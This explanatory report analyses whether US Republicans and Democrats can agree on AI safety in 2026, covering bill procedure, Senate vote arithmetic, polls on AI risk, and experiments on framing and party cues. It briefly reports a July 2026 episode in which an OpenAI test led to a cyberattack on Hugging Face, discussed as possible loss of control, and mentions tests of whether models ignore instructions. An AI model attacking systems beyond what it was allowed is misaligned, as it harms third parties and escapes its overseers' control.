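# Agreement between Republicans and Democrats on AI safety: which risk questions allow it, and why

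## What would count as agreement between the parties on AI safety?

In American politics, AI safety is the question of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, and what government should do about it. Two months before the November 2026 midterm elections, lawmakers in both parties were offering proposals because they feared that companies could lose control of their most capable systems, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But people who share a worry may still want quite different laws, and a law that both parties vote for may not outlast the next election. So it helps to settle first what the parties would have to agree about, and how much they would have to do for it to count as agreement.

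### The systems, the tests and the risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, and sometimes also by the developer's revenue. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Thresholds this high affect only a few large companies, which makes such laws easier to support for lawmakers who generally dislike regulation.

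An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To test an ability, an evaluator might ask the model to break into a simulated company network. To test a tendency, the evaluator might give it ordinary work and check whether it ignores instructions that get in the way. Developers evaluate their own models, but Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" in a letter described in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

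In an independent audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety claims and procedures. An audit is broader than an evaluation because the auditor may also check whether the company did what it promised. California enacted two laws on audits in 2026. SB 813, according to LaCasse, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" that will assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and is meant to keep unregistered firms from doing audits.

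The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the federal government's body for testing AI models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, some months after the presidency changed party. It began by testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

Five risks come up most often in the political debate. The first is misuse, where someone uses a model to attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, where a model acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it and they cannot readily stop it. The third is harm to children, chiefly from chatbots, and the fourth is the loss of jobs to automation. The fifth is bias, a word the parties tend to use differently. Democrats mostly mean unequal treatment by race or sex, in hiring for example, while Republicans more often mean a political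 slant in a chatbot's answers.

These categories overlap. In July 2026 a test that OpenAI was running led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hawley wrote to OpenAI about a planned Senate investigation. The episode could be classed as a computer security problem or as a loss of control. Hawley and Blumenthal treated it as both when they warned of "rogue AI agent swarms" that could damage the country's "cyber infrastructure". The classification matters because a senator who thinks loss of control is fanciful may still vote for better computer security.

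### Agreeing on a problem and agreeing on a tool

Every proposal has a problem definition and a policy tool. The problem might be that companies keep secrets, that hiring software discriminates, or that nobody can be sure of controlling the next model. The tool might be disclosure, audits, licensing or liability. People can agree on the problem without agreeing on the tool, or the reverse.

In September 2026, members of Congress faced a shared problem but did not agree on a remedy. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly said they feared that their companies' products endangered human existence. Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a vote on their bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, while Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill to require a "kill switch" that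 a human could activate. According to LaCasse, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was also planning a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause AI development more broadly. In an interview that Solender quoted, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned Congress to "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. These remedies are not all versions of one idea, and they don't divide along party lines alone.

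People can also support the same measure without agreeing on what the danger is. LaCasse reported that in the same weeks more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right signed a letter asking the Trump administration to publish details of its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Someone who suspects the government of favoring big companies and someone who fears human extinction could both want those details released.

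Agreement of this second kind may be solid, or it may be pseudo-consensus, in which sides that want different things settle on a weak measure but would split over a stronger one. The test is whether they still agree when someone proposes adding an enforceable duty.

### Shared goals, opposed goals and party reputations

Political scientists describe much of this with two terms from Donald Stokes, who was arguing against a model of elections that the economist Anthony Downs published in 1957. Downs placed voters and parties on a single line running from less government intervention to more. Each voter prefers parties closer to their own favorite point, so a party gains or loses votes by moving along the line. In *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, Stokes (1963) replied that the space in which American parties really compete is "very unlike a single ideological dimension".

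Part of Stokes's reason was that some issues don't have a range of positions for parties to move along. No candidate runs in favor of corruption, for example. Stokes called these valence issues, where everyone shares the goal and voters judge which party will deliver it. He counted Prohibition as a position issue, where the parties or the voters want opposing things. Parties still fight hard over valence issues such as corruption, with each accusing the other of it.

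Preventing an epidemic that someone engineered with a chatbot's help is close to a pure valence issue, while whether a federal agency may forbid a company to release a model is a position issue. Most arguments about AI safety start with the first kind of issue and soon move to the second. Johnson's remark illustrates a further complication. Innovation is also a shared goal, and two people who want both safety and innovation can end up on opposite sides of a bill because they rank them differently.

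Schneider's *Memorandum of interest* (1978), written for a conference on issue voting, sorts issues by whether they are divisive, which is Stokes's distinction, and by whether the parties offer a clear choice on them. The second property is useful for a new subject like AI because voters may divide sharply over a proposal before they know which party supports it, when their disagreement isn't yet partisan.

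AI safety can become partisan through issue ownership, which means that the public associates a subject with one party. John Petrocik popularized the idea in a 1996 article. Voters have tended to associate crime, the military and taxes with Republicans, and health care, education and the welfare state with Democrats. A party generally does better when a campaign is about the subjects it owns, so it has a reason to keep raising them, and the other party has a reason to talk about something else. AI is new enough that neither party necessarily owns it, but voters may associate a particular AI issue with the party that owns a similar, older subject. For example, they may see an AI-assisted attack on a power grid as a defense issue and help for workers displaced by AI as welfare.

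### The path of a bill

A federal bill often begins as a discussion draft, a text that its drafters circulate for comment before introducing the bill. The draft has no formal standing and commits nobody. The first official step is introducing the bill, which a single member of either chamber can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's research staff, describes the steps after that.

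The bill goes to a committee, whose chair always belongs to the majority party and decides whether the bill gets any attention. Most bills get little. A hearing is optional. The important step is the markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Many bills never reach the floor even after that.

In the House, the majority's leaders largely control the floor. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows forty minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Most bills that reach the House floor are considered this way. The leaders can instead have the Rules Committee, where the majority has nine seats to the minority's four, write special terms that let the bill pass by a simple majority.

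The Senate works differently because its rules don't let a simple majority end debate on most bills. Senators who refuse to let debate end are filibustering. To stop them, sixteen senators file a motion for cloture, and the Senate normally votes on it on the second day of session after that. The motion needs the votes of three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, and even if it passes, up to thirty more hours of consideration can follow. Opponents can usually filibuster twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Because the threshold is based on all senators, not only those present, an absence hurts the bill as much as a no vote.

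Both chambers must then pass the same text. The president has ten days, Sundays excluded, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which rarely happens. A bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors have to start again.

Supporters of a measure that would never get floor time on its own try to attach it to a "must-pass" bill, one that Congress considers unacceptable to let fail. The usual examples are the annual defense authorization and the bills that fund the government. This is easier in the Senate than in the House, because in most circumstances Senate rules don't require an amendment to concern the subject of the bill. Supporters often try this during the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress in January, when deadlines are close and members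 who have lost or are retiring can still vote.

### A scale of agreement

With the path in view, one can arrange the evidence for agreement between the parties from weak to strong.

Similar poll answers are the weakest form of agreement. They show that Republican and Democratic voters respond alike to a question worded a particular way, but not how much those voters care, what they would give up, or whether their representatives feel any pressure.

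Joint sponsorship is slightly better evidence of agreement. Legislators seek cosponsors to show that an idea has support, and a bill with a sponsor from each party shows that at least one politician on each side will defend it in public. But those two may hold unusual views within their parties, and neither has yet had to win over a colleague.

A committee vote involves more people and a definite text. But committees rarely mark up a bill unless they expect it to pass, so the number of minority members who voted yes is more informative than the approval itself. Committee members are also not a representative sample of their parties.

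A roll-call vote on the floor records each member's position. If a bill passes by voice vote or unanimous consent, we learn only that nobody objected strongly enough to stop it. A vote on a must-pass package is even weaker evidence of support for any one provision, since a senator may vote for a defense bill to pay the troops without endorsing an AI provision in it.

Enacting a law requires both chambers and, nearly always, the president. Solender points to the Congress of 2021 and 2022 as evidence that the parties can do this together. In the wake of the pandemic and the January 6 attack, it passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion semiconductor and research law, and the first major gun safety law in decades, all with votes from both parties. The crises helped, and an agreement made in a crisis may be narrower than it looks.

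The hardest test of agreement is whether a program survives a change of power. If the other party takes over and keeps a program it could have ended, the support was probably real, or at least the program had become too useful to drop. The program's legal form matters because a new president can redirect an office that rests on executive action, but repealing a statute takes another statute. Survival can also be hard to judge, because a body can keep its staff and much of its work under a new name and mission.

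The steps do not always come in this order. Bills sometimes skip committee, and one party can enact some budget measures without the other's agreement. The same scale applies to state legislatures, with their own voting rules in place of the Senate's.

### How many votes from the other side

From January 2027, Democrats will have 56 senators, counting two who caucus with the party (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*; Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Republicans will have the other 44. In the House, Democrats had secured at least 258 of 435 seats by November 22 (PBS News, 2026, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*). The arithmetic below assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

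| Action | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| End debate on a bill in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
| Pass a bill in the House by simple majority | 218 of 435 | 0 |
| Pass a bill in the House under suspension of the rules | 290 of 435 | at most 32 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | at most 32 |

The bill needs at least four Republican votes, plus one more for each Democrat who votes no or is absent. A bill that starts with the support of all 44 Republicans needs 16 Democrats.

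With 56 seats, Democrats might struggle to find the four Republican votes they would need to end a filibuster. Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026) quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, who calls Lisa Murkowski of Alaska "pretty much" the only plausible Republican vote for most Democratic bills. Her vote would bring the total to 57. AI could be an exception, since Hawley already has a testing bill with a Democrat, but adding his vote would bring the total only to 58. Even if four Republicans did join, they would be about 9 percent of their party's senators, which is enough to end a filibuster but rather weak evidence that the two parties agree.

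During the lame-duck session of late 2026, Republicans are the ones who need votes from the other party. They entered the election with 53 Senate seats to the Democrats' 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*), so a bill with every Republican behind it needs seven Democrats to reach 60 votes. It may need eight before the session ends, because Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's special election, can replace a Republican from mid-December if the Senate is still sitting, and otherwise on January 3 (Brown, 2026, *Answering your questions*).

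Democrats could also change the rule. Greene (2026) reported in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* that a simple majority can in effect override the Senate's rules, but that the party is divided over whether to do it. Democrats would need 51 votes, because a Republican vice president would break ties, and could lose five of their own. They could then pass an AI bill in the Senate without Republican votes, but Donald Trump could still veto it until January 2029. Overriding his veto would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 32 Republican representatives.

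## Do Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI risk?

Poll answers are a weak form of agreement, but they show how much freedom voters give their representatives to act. Similar shares of Republican and Democratic voters worry about AI, and majorities of both want more regulation. Democrats worry more intensely, though, and the two groups disagree about whom to trust to regulate it.

### Worry and the wish for rules

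Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults, mostly online, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65 percent said too little, including 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans. The full results, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), show that 39 percent of Republicans chose "about the right amount" and only 7 percent chose "too much", compared with 9 percent of Democrats. When the center asked again in June and July, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said too little. The overall share rose to 68 percent, a change within the margin of error.

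A year earlier, in April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked a national sample about a stronger proposition, that the government should strictly regulate AI. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, reported that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans agreed. Sixty percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. Party made no significant difference to views on regulation once the team accounted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But most conservatives are Republicans, so holding ideology constant removes much of what separates the parties. The result therefore means that a Republican and a Democrat of similar background and ideology tend to answer alike, which is a narrower claim than that the parties agree.

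Republicans and Democrats match most closely on a question the Pew Research Center asks regularly, about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. The Democratic figure had risen from 31 percent in 2021, while the Republican figure had fallen nine points since 2023, so the match may not last. In June 2026, 52 percent of all adults were more concerned, according to a survey of 3,488 people (Pew Research Center, 2026).

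Surveys that count mild and strong worry together can also make the parties look closer than they are. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults by telephone how concerned they were about AI. 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned, but 49 percent of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. The same may be true of a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), in which 85 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society.

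By the fall of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and public warnings from AI companies' own staff, pollsters were asking more pointed questions. Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27 for its September release, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Seventy-three percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More were worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 percent) when asked to choose between the two. Eighty-six percent supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Even if all the opponents were Republicans, most Republicans would not have opposed the requirement.

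*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, found that 76 percent of Democrats but only 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly. Yet about eight in ten adults wanted the government to put a high priority on keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Both shares were similar across the parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats to the environment. Human control looks here like what Stokes called a valence issue, one where voters share the same goal, though they disagree about what they would trade for it.

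Children's safety draws similar support. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against preemption (federal law overriding state AI laws), surveyed almost 6,200 people, most of them in Michigan and five Republican-leaning states and the rest in a national sample. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that about 80 percent nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. Given four descriptions of AI's future, 36 percent of voters chose "a big threat", 35 percent "concerning", 21 percent "intriguing" and 8 percent "exciting".

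### Whom to trust

People can want AI regulation without trusting the regulator. Pew asked about confidence in government and companies in 2024 and again in February 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 adults. The figures below, from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), are the shares with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
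|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the parties swapped positions. Many people seem to take "the US government" to mean the current administration. If so, a federal testing program could lose one party's trust at each change of president, even if its work stayed the same. A separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025 is consistent with this interpretation. Anderson and Bishop found that 54 percent of Republicans but 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats.

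Republicans and Democrats have also started to differ in their views of AI companies. In an annual ranking of corporate reputations reported by The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, in its first year on the list, had a gap of one point. Earlier that year, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. People may judge an AI company partly by its relationship with the president, though one company's score in one year is weak evidence. Neither party's voters show much trust in the industry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Widespread distrust of both the government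 and the companies may help explain why standards described as "independent" are so popular.

Voters in both parties worry about AI's effect on jobs, but Democrats worry more. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm employment. In the spring survey, 50 percent of employed Democrats worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32 percent of employed Republicans.

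### When the question names politicians

In the spring Annenberg survey, the same respondents also said whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job of regulating AI if she were president instead of Donald Trump. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said better. That gap of 65 points compares with 24 points on whether government had done too little.

The 65-point gap on AI was the smallest of the eight issues the center tested, as it stressed, but only a little smaller than the next. The gap was 66 points on lowering prescription drug prices and in the mid-70s on most of the other issues. The share of people who expected no difference is better evidence that AI is still unsettled. Twenty-two percent in each party said Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration.

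*Trump and AI* (2026), a smaller online poll of 1,007 likely voters in September 2026, shows the same contrast. Eighty percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but 86 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy. The document does not name the poll's sponsor, so it deserves less weight than Annenberg's survey.

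Neither poll shows that a politician's name changes anyone's mind about a policy. A Democrat may prefer Harris to Trump on every subject and still want the same testing law as a Republican. Researchers have to vary the name at random to find out whether it affects opinion, as some experiments do.

Voters do not yet clearly favor either party on AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. Only about half of each party's supporters chose their own party. Fox News (2026) also asked 1,001 registered voters in April 2026 which party would do better, and nearly everyone chose one of the two. The Democrats led 51 percent to 46, and 84 percent of Republicans chose their own party. Many people with no settled view of the parties on AI evidently answer out of party loyalty if the question gives them little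 other basis for choosing.

### Regulation against losing ground to China

Opponents of strict rules most often argue that regulation will let China take the lead. On April 3–7, 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead, and looser ones. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose the stricter rules. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

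Voters still supported regulation when the question mentioned the main argument against it, that regulating AI for safety could mean losing the lead to China. The answers don't show how much of a lead voters would give up or which rules they had in mind. A loss that is only possible is easy to accept, and some respondents probably didn't believe regulation would have that effect. The answers also can't safely be compared with those in the firm's March 2025 survey, in which majorities of both parties preferred stricter rules, because the drawback mentioned there was that American companies would become less competitive, which sounds milder than losing to China. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down.

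Other pollsters have asked about the same trade-off, and the cautious side came out ahead each time, but its share ranged from 43 percent to about 80 depending on the wording. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March 2026 whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let a country like China lead. Forty-three percent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33 percent said strict regulation was, and 23 percent were not sure. Republicans were slightly more worried about limited regulation than Democrats were, by 48 percent to 42, although a difference that small could be chance in a sample of this size. Balara (2025) reported that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored a "careful approach," which few people would say they oppose, and two in ten favored rapid progress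 to stay ahead of countries like China.

### Similar fears, different policies

People who agree that AI needs regulating may still disagree about what it will do. Sophie Borwein and four colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada for *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a paper in Public Opinion Quarterly (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and the job market, and whether it would assist workers or replace them.

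They then sorted the respondents by latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups in a set of answers. The researcher assumes that the population contains some number of groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. A computer finds the group sizes and probabilities that best fit the answers people gave. The researcher can then use these to calculate how likely a given person is to belong to each group.

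In an invented example, 30 percent of the public are pessimists and 70 percent are optimists. Each pessimist has a 90 percent chance of saying AI will replace workers and an 80 percent chance of saying it will harm consumers. For each optimist, the chances are 20 and 30 percent. Pessimists who give both answers make up 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 21.6 percent, of the public, and optimists who give both make up 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 4.2 percent. The chance that someone who gives both answers is a pessimist is therefore 21.6 divided by 25.8, or about 84 percent. The method doesn't use party affiliation, so if the types later match party, the researchers did not build that in.

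Borwein and her colleagues sorted people into four types. The most optimistic expected AI to help workers and bring consumers cheaper and better products. The most pessimistic expected companies to replace workers to save money, and foresaw widespread harm to consumers. The pessimists tended to support policies that delay or prevent job losses, while the optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs also followed existing political preferences, and the team warned that politicians could easily exploit the division.

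This does not necessarily contradict the Massachusetts finding that party hardly matters. The Massachusetts study measured views on whether the government should regulate AI, while this one measured what people thought would happen to the economy and which remedy they wanted. Because the four types concern economic gains and losses, they provide little evidence about whether voters would divide over tests for dangerous abilities.

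Surveys of local officials from a few years earlier show the same split between fears and remedies. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. The share of Republican officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 percent, and the Democratic share rose from 75 to 84 percent, which halved the gap. The president was a Democrat at the time, so the prospect of their own party doing the regulating does not explain the rise among Republicans.

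But officials from the two parties still disagreed on particular measures, even though they expected much the same effects from AI. Democrats gave more support to retraining, a universal basic income, stronger antitrust law, audits of hiring software, and rules requiring AI systems to be safe, robust and fair. Some of these proposals extend older party disputes to AI. That is less clearly true of the safety rule, which 72 percent of all the officials backed.

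### How firm the answers are

Support for AI safeguards in polls may partly reflect people's willingness to approve of almost any safeguard a pollster offers. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* that 81 percent of respondents in states with close Senate races favored "guardrails" and 6 percent favored no regulation. The only alternative was doing nothing, so a large majority was almost certain. Respondents can also agree with statements from opposing sides. When Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by public figures without the speakers' names, 44 percent agreed with Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Thirty-five percent agreed with the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks that the country should clear away red tape for AI companies, and only 21 percent disagreed.

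The habit of saying yes does not fully explain Republican support for regulating AI, because it would also lead Republicans to favor regulating other industries. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, asked 2,257 likely voters whether they worried more about too much or too little regulation, first of AI and then of business in general. On AI, 71 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans worried more about too little regulation. On business in general, 65 percent of Democrats still worried more about too little, but 61 percent of Republicans worried more about too much. Many Republicans seem to regard AI as an exception to their usual views on regulation.

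Another way to test for shallow answers is to brief people before asking them. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland does this with a briefing that covers AI's benefits as well as fears that attackers could use it to take down energy grids (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). After a similar briefing, 79 percent of Republicans favored a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulations (Program for Public Consultation, 2026). Support for regulation evidently doesn't collapse when people learn more, but people who have just read about attacks on the grid are thinking harder about the danger than most voters do.

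Opinions also held fairly steady over time. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys and measured how closely their answers in the two surveys were related, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). For AI's expected effect on the country, the figure was 0.64, which is too high for people to have been answering at random. The center did not give a figure for the question about regulation.

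The more serious weakness is that few voters made AI a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). AI became more prominent in the campaign after that, but at the time of the poll a legislator could have voted against a popular testing bill at little political risk. Low interest also leaves opinion open to influence. Hatz and colleagues point to research suggesting that once an issue has polarized, people tend to adopt their party leaders' position and pay less attention to the arguments.

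## How do framing and party labels change the reception of AI risk claims?

Most polls on AI describe a proposal without naming its backers. Voters who hear about a real bill usually learn who supports it and what reasons they give, and either can change what people think of it. Giving reasons involves framing, or emphasizing one aspect of an issue, such as national security or jobs, so that people judge the issue by it. Naming a backer gives voters a party cue, or information about which party or politician is behind the proposal. Researchers have studied framing and party cues for decades on subjects such as welfare and climate change, but have only recently begun to run experiments on AI.

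### Competing accounts of AI safety

Hawley and Blumenthal present AI safety as a national security issue when they warn that AI agents could damage the country's computer infrastructure. Hawley has also treated it as a consumer protection issue. In September 2025, he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers much as they sue the makers of other defective products. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, talks about economic security instead. In Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, he said voters worry most about whether AI would "devastate my economic future or my kids' economic future".

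Some politicians describe safety work as a threat to free speech. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, he complained that national security had been used to justify censorship. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives examples of suspicion toward AI from both parties. Trump and Elon Musk have called AI "woke", and Trump issued an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, warned in 2019 that machines automate human bias if nobody deals with it. So when a developer adjusts a model's answers about race or sex, the two sides may disagree about whether the change is a safety measure or censorship.

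The reason a developer gives for moderating what an AI system produces affects how many people accept it. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about different reasons for such moderation. In both countries, accuracy and safety had the most support, and correcting bias had less. Before looking at the answers, they had expected Republicans to accept moderation more readily for safety than for correcting bias, because safety fits conservative concerns about security.

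Distrust of AI companies can be a reason to oppose either strict rules or weak ones. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation in its own favor. Toscano and Stone instead claim that investors are behind the effort to stop states from regulating AI. They note that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, sent Congress its own proposal shortly after Trump told Sacks to help draft a national framework.

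Researchers who study the present harms of AI sometimes object to talk of extinction. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They argued that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm AI systems were already doing.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on whether warnings of extinction distract the public. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. *Worries about AI are usually complements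 not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the result to support the broader argument in its title. However, the experiments only covered what ordinary people worry about. A new subject could still crowd out an old one in Congress, which has limited time for hearings, or at foundations, which have limited money for research.

### When voters know the sponsor

The best-known experiment on party cues is about welfare. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen chose 79 college students with strong party loyalties and strong views on welfare. He gave them a realistic newspaper report about a state welfare plan he had invented. Some read about a plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, along with food stamps, full medical insurance and college tuition. Others read about a plan that paid $250 a month and cut families off for life after a year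 and a half. For each plan, half the students read that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported it. The other half read the reverse.

The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). Liberals gave it 5.46 on average if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 if Republicans supported it and 2.69 if Democrats did. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no measurable effect on either group's ratings. Yet when Cohen asked what had shaped their views, the students rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of the typical party member's beliefs at 3.25.

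Although he had not predicted it, Cohen also found that a plan did better when its supporters seemed to be going against their party's usual position. With Republican backing, the generous plan scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. With Democratic backing, the harsh plan scored 4.59 and the generous one 3.88, although this smaller difference could be due to chance. If the same is true of AI, a Republican who wants to regulate technology companies may be more persuasive than a Democrat making the same argument.

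Effects this large are unlikely among voters in general. Cohen studied committed partisans, told them that the parties were almost completely opposed, and chose an issue that Republicans and Democrats had fought over for decades. He argues that cues matter most when people can interpret a proposal in several ways and think it involves their party. Few voters know how frontier models are tested, so they could interpret a testing proposal in many ways, but it is less clear that they see testing as a party matter. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), which draws on a survey of state legislators and case studies of state laws, attributes early bipartisan support for AI bills to the newness of the subject. That advantage will shrink as politicians take sides.

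A sponsor may also lose more support in the other party than they gain in their own. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical US free trade agreement. People supported the agreement significantly less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. Hearing about a political fight over a policy can also reduce support for it. Curry (2015) described a made-up transportation policy to four groups. Three of them also read about party conflict or about tactics such as filibusters, and they generally approved of the policy less than the group that read only about its contents.

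### An invented example, and a missing experiment

Suppose researchers tell a sample of Democrats and Republicans about a proposal for a federal agency to test frontier models before their release. They randomly assign each person to hear of a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor or no sponsor. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Share in favor (invented) | No sponsor | Democratic sponsor | Republican sponsor |
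|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 82% | 66% |
| Republicans | 65% | 48% | 72% |
| Party gap (Democrats minus Republicans) | 10 points | 34 points | −6 points |

The cue effect is the change in support from the figure with no sponsor. A Democratic sponsor raises support among Democrats by 7 points (82 − 75) and lowers it among Republicans by 17 (48 − 65), so the party gap grows by 24 points, from 10 to 34. A Republican sponsor lowers support among Democrats by 9 points and raises it among Republicans by 7. This moves the gap 16 points the other way, leaving Republicans 6 points more supportive than Democrats.

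If the sample has equal numbers from each party, total support is 70 percent with no sponsor, 65 percent with a Democrat and 69 percent with a Republican. Judging by these totals alone, the sponsor would hardly seem to matter. But a Republican legislator would notice that most Republican voters no longer support the proposal once a Democrat sponsors it. Researchers would need a fairly large sample to detect such effects. With 500 Republicans in each group, the 17-point fall would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

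The invented figures for no sponsor are close to real ones. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. The other two columns have no real counterpart, because no published experiment appears to have randomly varied which party a frontier-testing proposal was attributed to.

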